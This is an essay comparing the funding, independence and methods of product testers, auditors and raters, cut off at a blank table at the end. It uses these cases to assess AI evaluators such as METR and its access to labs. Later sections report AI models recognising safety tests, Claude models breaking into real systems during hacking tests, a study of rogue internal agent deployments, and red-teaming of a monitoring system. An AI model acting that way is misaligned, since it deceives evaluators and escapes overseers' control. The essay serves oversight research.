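A trial judge dismissed Suzuki's case against Consumers Union in 2000, but two of three appeals judges revived it in 2002. Judge Wallace Tashima wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Consumers Union "sought to produce a predetermined result". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the evidence included that the Samurai had gone through the course repeatedly before it tipped, and that staff cheered when it did. Suzuki said that after early runs failed to tip the vehicle, the magazine's editorial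 director had threatened to roll it himself if nobody else could. An executive who was not a test driver then got the vehicle to tip, and Consumers Union changed the course to reproduce what had happened.

Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because a safety tester ought to look for the conditions in which a vehicle fails, much as AISI's experts look for an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. One genuine example is enough to show that the Samurai can tip in an emergency turn. But the magazine was telling readers that the Samurai was worse than its rivals, and to show that, it had to test the rivals on the same altered course, with drivers who tried just as hard to tip them. Otherwise, a tester who keeps changing the test until one product fails, and then stops, will usually get the result they hoped for.

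Consumers Union also cited the Samurai test in several special issues and fund-raising drives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims*. Its rules about advertising and free samples did not address the incentive to produce results it could use in this way.

No jury decided whether the test was rigged. In 2003 thirteen of the appeals court's 25 judges let the ruling stand while eleven dissented, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The two sides settled in 2004, and each claimed a limited victory. In a statement published with its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, Consumers Union said that it stood behind the test, had retracted nothing and had paid Suzuki nothing.

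Consumers Union had spent more than $5 million defending itself against Suzuki by the time it asked the Supreme Court to intervene. It could afford that because it had millions of subscribers. An evaluator as small as METR might have to give in to a lab with a much weaker case.

### The car seats of 2007

The clearest evidence that people acted on Consumer Reports' ratings comes from its worst mistake, the crash tests of twelve infant car seats it published in January 2007, in which it found only two worth buying. US safety tests for child seats covered only frontal crashes at 30 mph, and the magazine wanted to match the government's tougher tests for cars, which included a side impact at 38 mph.

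The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded from the data that the side-impact tests represented a crash at more than 70 mph. When NHTSA tested the same seats in the conditions the magazine had claimed, they stayed in place, according to an agency statement quoted in Wright (2007). The speed was about twice the intended 38 mph, which suggests how the error arose. When a car travelling at 38 mph hits a stationary car of similar weight, the two move off together at roughly half that speed, so a rig that jolts the seat by the full 38 mph imitates a collision at about twice the intended speed.

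Consumer Reports withdrew its article on infant car seats about two weeks after publishing it. In *Consumer Reports Withdraws Infant Car Seat Report*, it said it was reviewing both the tests and the article. Claims Journal (2007) reported that Consumer Reports had told its 6.3 million print and online readers to disregard the findings and had promised to retest the seats. The Claims Journal article also mentioned smaller past errors, including one about dog food ingredients and another, a year earlier, about how fast hybrid cars lose value.

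Uri Simonsohn realised that *Consumer Reports*' botched car-seat ratings had created a natural experiment. Strong sales of highly rated products don't prove that anybody reads the ratings, because a good product also pleases its owners, who tell their friends. These ratings were essentially random, so any effect on prices had to come from the ratings themselves. In *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, Simonsohn analysed 5,471 online auctions that ended before, during and after the two weeks in which people thought the ratings were valid. Buyers bid more for the top-rated seats and less for the poorly rated ones, but promptly stopped when the magazine retracted the ratings.

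The second result surprised him because earlier research had led him to expect that people would be unable to correct their opinions, he told Knowledge at Wharton. Parents choosing a car seat may pay closer attention than volunteers in a laboratory, and a retraction in the national news is hard to miss. But the buyers also believed Consumer Reports when it said it had been wrong. That trust was more useful than recognition of the Good Housekeeping seal because it responded to evidence.

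NHTSA could catch the error because it had the magazine's data, could get the same seats and knew how to crash-test them. A mistake in a test of an unreleased AI model might go unnoticed for much longer, since usually only the lab could repeat the test.

### Stiftung Warentest

Germany's federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, a consumer testing foundation, in 1964. The foundation buys products anonymously from retailers, sends them to independent laboratories with instructions on how to test them, and publishes ratings from "very good" to "unsatisfactory" in magazines without advertisements.

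State funding frees Stiftung Warentest from having to please manufacturers or sell alarming stories, but it invites the suspicion that the foundation will go easy on the government or on important national industries. The government responded by building up an endowment large enough to replace its annual grants. The foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, records that 2023 was the last year it received federal money, 59 years after its founding.

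The foundation also hears from its critics before the test. According to a presentation on the website of Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, the project leaders draft a design, discuss it with an advisory board of people from industry, consumer groups and science, and then make the final decision. Manufacturers can use these meetings to argue for an easier test, but they have to do so before anyone knows which product will fail. A company that had a chance to object to the method and didn't will find it harder to call the method absurd afterwards.

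German courts gave this way of working legal weight. A leading maker of ski bindings sued over a comparison in the foundation's magazine in November 1969, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case on December 9, 1975. A Munich court restated the standard in a 2023 judgment published in the database Gesetze Bayern. A comparative test is normally lawful if the testers are neutral and competent and make a genuine effort to get the facts right. Their method and conclusions must also be defensible, which the court explains as open to reasonable discussion.

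The German standard is closer than the American one to what a reader wants to know. The judges in the Bose case asked whether the magazine had lied, while a German judge asks whether competent people tested the product fairly. Testers can still be wrong under the German standard, because their conclusion must be defensible but need not be the only one possible. When BDI, the federation of German industry, wrote its guide to the case law, no court had ever ordered the foundation to pay damages in a final judgment.

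The foundation has less protection when it states a fact it cannot prove, as its dispute with the chocolate maker Ritter Sport showed. In late 2013 it rated Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate unsatisfactory because of the label, not because of anything harmful in the bar. The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation said that one flavouring, piperonal, was artificial. It had found piperonal in the chocolate, but had inferred that it was artificial from what it knew about how manufacturers could produce it. Ritter Sport and its supplier insisted that the flavouring was natural. A Munich court barred the foundation from repeating the claim, and an appeals court upheld the ban in September 2014.

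The foundation's chemists had measured something real, but the accusation inferred from it was unjustified. AI evaluators make a similar inference when they judge what a model intended from what it did. AISI avoided this inference in its August 2026 incident report by leaving open whether the agents knew that their targets were real.

The foundation lost another case in Munich that December. According to LHR, the law firm that won the case, a court temporarily barred the foundation from keeping a company on a list of dubious investments with the inaccurate statement that prosecutors were investigating the people responsible.

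The foundation seems to have kept its influence despite these defeats. In another guide, BDI tells companies that three in four Germans regularly consult Stiftung Warentest, the public consumer advice centres or similar organisations before they buy, and that a good verdict can raise sales. That figure is based on what people say they do, and it covers more than the foundation. But an industry federation probably wouldn't write guides on dealing with a tester if its members could ignore the verdicts. The foundation also lets manufacturers use its verdicts in advertising, and has charged them for a licence since 2013. Consumers Union's old ban on such advertising may therefore have helped its reputation without being essential to a tester's success.

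### Which came first

Consumers' Research and Consumers Union make a useful comparison because they began with nearly the same method. Both were nonprofits that sold laboratory results to their readers, and in 1938 they were about the same size. Consumers' Research even had the better premises, but in the decades after the war it had only a little over 100,000 subscribers. It stopped testing in 1983 and was down to 12,855 subscribers by 1994. Consumers Union, now called Consumer Reports, has about five million members.

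Freedom from company money cannot explain that difference. Williams blames Schlink, who kept control within a small circle hostile to outsiders and gave up the chance to recruit the best engineers. Time noted in 1938 that Consumers Union also benefited from the goodwill of unions and the liberal press, which helped it find readers. Its political sympathies helped it grow, but later got it onto a list of subversive organisations.

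Consumers Union had its funding rules almost from the beginning, but much of what now makes Consumer Reports convincing came after it had an audience. Subscribers' money paid for better tests and for lawyers. It also took years before readers could compare the magazine's ratings with their own experience of a refrigerator, and before events proved it right about cigarettes. Stiftung Warentest had public money eleven years before it had its legal standard.

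An AI evaluator can adopt a strict funding policy on its first day, but building a track record takes time. Until it has one, it has to persuade people much as Consumers Union did in the 1930s, when it had honest intentions, few resources and much borrowed equipment. Consumers Union borrowed from universities, private laboratories and the government, whereas METR gets free tokens and access to unreleased models from the companies whose products it tests.

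## When industry, insurers or governments pay for testing

Consumers Union kept manufacturers' money out of its tests, but many testers take money from an industry, and some of them have still earned trust. Many electrical goods carry the mark of a laboratory that their makers pay, and American car buyers consult crash tests that insurance companies fund. But bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. These cases differ mainly in whether the payer loses money when a report is wrong and whether anyone checks the tester's work.

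### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers paid to set up Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for fire and electrical safety. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Engineering Progress* (2019), UL's own history. He moved to Chicago in 1893 to work for the city's association of fire insurers and inspected the electrical installations at that year's World's Fair. The association and another insurers' group then gave him money for a small laboratory, which he opened with $350 of equipment.

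An insurer that recommends a bad fire door has to pay when the building burns down, so it wants to know which doors fail. When manufacturers later began paying Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for testing in place of insurers, UL had the same kind of conflict of interest as Apollo Research, which charges the labs it evaluates.

UL's main protection was that it kept checking products after approving them. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a history of the company, says that UL's first label, for a fire extinguisher, dates from 1905 and that Merrill began regular inspections at the manufacturer's plant the same year. In an early description reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 91.00* (2012), UL said it had inspectors at about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries. They compared each factory's output with the sample UL had tested, and only matching goods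 got the label. In some industries UL also followed up on labelled goods in the field.

A manufacturer that sent in a carefully built sample and then sold something cheaper would therefore risk losing the label. AI developers can also change a product after an outside test, and the GPT-4 that METR tested was not the version OpenAI released.

By 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers had carried UL's mark, according to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. That shows how widely manufacturers used the label, but the Good Housekeeping seal was popular too. Most of these accounts of the early inspections come from UL, and they don't compare the goods UL followed up with similar goods it didn't.

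### Crash tests paid for by insurers

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Insurers pay out less when their customers drive cars that protect them, and a flattering rating for a weak car wouldn't reduce those payments. An insurer might like to use falsely poor ratings as an excuse to charge more, but it would probably lose the overcharged customers to a competitor.

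Since 1995 the institute had rated cars by crashing 40% of the front end into a deformable barrier at 40 mph, and ratings had improved markedly. In August 2012 it published the first results of a harder test, in which only 25% of the front end, on the driver's side, hit a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at the same speed. This resembles a crash in which the front corner of a car hits a tree or pole. According to Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012), such small-overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats.

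The institute first tested eleven luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal reported that the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. Four cars were rated marginal, and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were rated poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Many cars flunk new type of crash test* listed BMW among the makes with poor ratings, although the BMW 3 Series was rated marginal.

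Insurers gain when carmakers have to improve their cars, so a carmaker could have complained, with some basis, that the institute introduced a new test just as cars were getting good at the old one. But records of real crashes can show whether a test measures anything useful. Farmer (2005), a researcher at the institute, found that drivers of cars rated good in the 1995 test had 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor.

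Farmer's result doesn't validate the 2012 test, and people who buy well-rated cars may differ from other drivers in ways that affect their risk. Still, it is evidence about the crash test itself, and readers can weigh it without first deciding whether they trust insurers. AI evaluators have far fewer real accidents to compare their scores with, so sceptical readers must rely more on the method and the source.

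### Carmakers against Euro NCAP

In 1997 the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) began publishing crash ratings with the backing of governments, motoring groups and consumer groups. It crashed each car head-on and ran a trolley with a deformable front into the driver's door at 30 mph. A car could earn up to four stars for protecting its occupants. Of the seven small cars in the first batch, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP*, while the Rover 100 got one star and went off sale a few months later.

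Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* recounts that leading carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four. It was the only one of 13 family cars in that round to do so, according to its result sheet from Euro NCAP (1997). Five others got three stars, The Independent's *The high road to disaster* reported.

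Volvo's S40 earned four stars from Euro NCAP five months after competing carmakers called a four-star car impossible. That is very little time to redesign a car, so Volvo could probably build one before its competitors made the claim. The S40 was a better answer than pointing out that carmakers had an obvious reason to complain, because it refuted the complaint without anyone having to judge motives.

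A similar argument followed when Euro NCAP added a fifth star. The Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars in June 2001. The European Commission's *Car safety* mentions a suggestion that the requirements were too severe for small cars. The Renault Modus, a small car, met them in November 2004, more than three years after the Laguna, so Renault may well have designed it with the test in mind.

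Manufacturers had a role in Euro NCAP's testing even though the programme had public backing. Euro NCAP let Volvo repeat the frontal test of its S70 because the car had left the factory without a part meant to protect the knees. Volvo later commissioned a test in which the side of the car hit a pole, and the result raised the S70 from three stars to four. Euro NCAP stated on the car's result sheet that Volvo had commissioned this test. Readers needed to know that because a company presumably pays for an optional test only when it expects to pass.

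Carmakers now use NCAP stars in their advertisements. According to The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle*, a five-star rating could be "a passport to increased sales", and some industry experts thought people put too much emphasis on the stars. A good rating is therefore marketing, but it is still informative to buyers because a car has to pass the test to get it.

Max Mosley, Euro NCAP's first chairman, said on its twentieth anniversary that thousands of people were alive because of the programme. He may be right, but cars might also have become safer without it, and its history alone can't show how much safer.

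### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer, the borrower, is to repay it. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Issuers want high ratings so that they can borrow more cheaply. They get that benefit even if a rating is wrong, and investors bear the resulting loss.

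Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond in this period and afterward as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. If S&P had simply become more optimistic about the economy, its other ratings would probably have risen too.

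Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It reinterpreted the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues had found as a sign that ratings had become more informative. Both interpretations could be right if the new fees paid for better research and also made S&P more lenient with weak borrowers.

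Whatever the effect in the 1970s, the agencies failed badly thirty years later, when banks were bundling home loans into securities. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes figures from a hearing of the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% later lost the rating.

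The 83% figure does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because an honest agency with a bad model of the housing market could have made the same mistake. The inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, said that rating agencies and banks had too often relied on mathematical models instead of judgement. It also found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies". A Senate subcommittee's report, covered in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, named inaccurate triple-A ratings as a key cause of the crisis. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over claims that they had inflated mortgage ratings, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

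These investors did not discount the agencies' findings enough. The agencies had a reputation going back about a century, which one might have expected them to protect. But at a hearing in 2010, the chairman of a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said that trust in the agencies "has been broken".

UL and the rating agencies both charged the companies they judged, but UL had more chances to notice its mistakes. Inspectors could compare a newly made extinguisher with the approved sample, and faulty ones would fail one at a time. The triple-A mortgage securities failed together, after Moody's had rated thousands of them. An AI evaluator that measures everyday cheating is more like UL, while one that gives an opinion on the risk of catastrophe is more like Moody's, because its mistakes may not show until it is too late.

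### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These histories don't show whether a tester did well because of who paid or for some other reason. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this question, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that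 price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Chance decided which half would move to a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
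- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking oddly low.

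Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system reduced that gap by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, these figures imply that an auditor's report of a reading within the limit was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

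Some auditing firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. For the same reason, people who argue over the integrity of METR's staff may be paying too much attention to character.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

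This pattern fits the way the regulator imposed penalties. It usually threatened closure or cut off the power only when a plant was far over the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. AI evaluators usually have no regulator with such powers to back them. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore make their reports more accurate without making the labs do much about the findings.

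Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure each one separately. They expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can simply keep the money, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, though the researchers treat this as tentative.

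By a rough estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits. It ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They also cite signs of a similar problem in finance, where Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single credit rating agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated new ones.

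The polluting plants in Gujarat all wanted low readings, whereas a lab might gain or lose from a report that its model is dangerous. Assigning and paying evaluators centrally would reduce the lab's influence whether the lab stood to gain or lose. It would not correct for an evaluator's own convictions, but a back-check by people with different convictions might.

### The road tests that caught Volkswagen

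Government tests can fail even when the testers have no conflict of interest. American regulators measured emissions from diesel cars in a laboratory, on a kind of treadmill, using published driving patterns. Volkswagen's software detected those patterns and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Official checks on cars already in use had not revealed the problem either.

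In WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), Dan Carder, who led the team that exposed the difference, compared the published test to showing a student all the exam questions beforehand. AI models that recognise safety tests create a similar problem, even if nobody programmed them to.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid $70,000 for the study by Carder's team of five at West Virginia University. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The sponsor got the opposite of what it expected, which is a reason to trust the result. The team found its test cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, in Los Angeles.

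The researchers drove the cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. The university had helped develop similar equipment after an earlier scandal, in which truck engines also behaved differently in the laboratory. In May 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third was generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads. Yet the two worst cars passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

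Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Carder told Kimball (2015), in *The research team that caught Volkswagen*, that the researchers could not tell whether manipulation or a technical fault was the cause. According to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, the team presented the results in San Diego in the spring of 2014 with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience, but much of the media missed them.

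The California Air Resources Board then tested Volkswagen cars itself and, with the EPA, asked the company increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that suggested innocent mechanical faults. On September 3, 2015, the company's engineers admitted that the cars contained the software. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the board credited the university's study with raising the first questions and estimated that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

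The measurements were as accurate in 2014 as after Volkswagen's admission. The researchers had not concluded that Volkswagen was cheating, so a reader in 2014 had good reason not to conclude it either. But it would have been a mistake to dismiss the measurements because they came from a small team with three borrowed cars. The regulators also ran their own tests, and they could demand answers because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its cars.

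### Which features have causal evidence

Only the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned a way of organising and paying for outside tests. The comparison of S&P with Moody's is the next best evidence, because the two agencies changed their fees at different times. All the other evidence comes from the history of one or two organisations.

| Feature | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned testers, central pay and back-checks together | Gujarat | A randomised experiment in one state over two years |
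| Pay that depends on accuracy | Gujarat, second year | A change in reports when the bonus began |
| More favourable ratings when the client pays | S&P after 1974 | A natural experiment, though researchers disagree about what the higher ratings mean |
| Inspections after approval | UL | One history, told mostly by UL |
| A payer that loses money from real accidents | UL's early years; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Two histories |
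| Public backing | Euro NCAP; American emissions tests | Two histories with opposite results |
| Confirmation by a regulator | Volkswagen | One history |

The link between crash ratings and deaths supports the institute's test, but it doesn't show that insurers' money made the test good. Public backing may have helped Euro NCAP stand up to carmakers, but Volkswagen still cheated on a government test whose procedure it knew in advance.

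The proposal for AI labs to pay evaluators through a common fund would copy one part of the Gujarat package. If the labs could still choose their evaluators, or if nobody repeated a sample of the tests, the Gujarat experiment would be weak evidence that the fund would work. A reader who hears that a lab paid for an evaluation should ask who chose the evaluator and who checked the work. If the lab chose the evaluator and nobody checked the work, the old audits in Gujarat are a good reason to discount a reassuring report heavily.

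## Who controls access, publication and redaction

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating obtained their test cars in Los Angeles and did not need the company's permission to drive them. An evaluator can similarly test an AI model that is already on sale without the lab's permission. But an unreleased model runs on the lab's own computers, so outsiders can test it only if the lab agrees. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily given evaluators this kind of access. A lab that grants access also decides how long the test lasts, keeps the records of what its models did, and can decline to invite the evaluator back.

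METR refuses company money, but that does not reduce its dependence on the companies. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and the same is true of any evaluator whose authority is not backed by law. Even so, evaluators working on these terms published a good deal in 2026 that was unflattering to the companies they evaluated.

### What an evaluator needs from a lab

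According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is more specific. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. Under the standard, evaluators should also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over their methods and how they present the results.

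Evaluators may need to see a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, only the reasoning showed that the model often suspected it was being tested, so an evaluator without access to it would have recorded an unqualified pass.

Only the lab has the records of what its models did, and even the lab may not know what is in them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (logs of a model's actions), Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case in August, in transcripts the first search had missed, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case might have stayed hidden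 if Anthropic had not been preparing to show its logs to an outsider. Readers still have to trust the larger search, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

Evaluators also need computing power, which labs often supply as free tokens. Adan and colleagues count this as giving evaluators only partial control, because the provider can withdraw the tokens.

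Labs have good reasons to be careful about access. METR disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Someone who could not break into a lab might try an evaluator with 35 employees. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to choose evaluators carefully and keep some material from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from an evaluator who has agreed to protect it.

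A contract may let the lab block a report altogether or redact passages, sometimes only those that contain non-public information. The lab may also ask for time to fix a problem before the report is published. Whatever the terms, an evaluator should be free to disclose that the lab removed something, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a report was censored.

### The Frontier Risk Report

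METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop it.

Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

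METR attached a "redaction summary statement" declaring that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can hold METR to this specific claim, and a leaked document could prove it false. But METR decided what counted as important, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark each removal.

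A company could also leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its information. If one lab in five had a serious problem and half of the labs with one dropped out, only one in nine of the labs in the published report would have a serious problem, even if METR described each of them perfectly. There is no evidence that any lab left this exercise, but under these terms a departure could have gone unannounced.

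METR was unusually open in writing that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it objected to. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Careful researchers often leave out claims they cannot defend, but a reader may wonder whether METR would have left out a flattering claim that was just as weak. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a comparison could have helped show whether it treats Anthropic more gently than Meta.

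One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to bring evaluators inside, so sending METR away would have embarrassed them. This strengthens METR's position somewhat while the public is paying attention.

### Criticism under a veto

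METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is a fair test of whether an invited evaluator will criticise its host, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do the review under older terms. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, had no employee-like access, and called their review relatively lightweight. It came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR, so METR had that access to lose.

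METR tentatively accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but it did not accept much of Anthropic's argument and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot inspect those examples, but they have some reason to believe METR about them because it was reporting something that Anthropic, its host, would not have liked. They would have less reason to believe secret evidence in Anthropic's favour.

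Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which is evidence against interference with the draft. That does not rule out self-censorship, because an evaluator who knows the host has a veto may leave a criticism out of the first draft.

METR has made such influence visible in other ways. When it expected Anthropic to revise an earlier risk report in May, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could still see the criticisms that had prompted changes. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately, so a sceptical reader could see how much of the argument the public evidence supported on its own.

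Besides Anthropic, METR has criticised another host, OpenAI. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

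Anthropic can still remove non-public information, and it removed a great deal from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

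Part of that estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

Because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

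Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This is plausible, because METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models so quickly, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have removed the same information. METR could say whether each redaction fitted the stated reason, but readers would have to trust METR on that too.

METR was also able to disclose an unfinished check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers now know that nobody outside the company verified the split, though this doesn't mean the answer would have been embarrassing. The arrangement is very different from bank supervision, because a bank cannot cancel an examiner's question.

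METR's deep access still gave it information that Anthropic had not published. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

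| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
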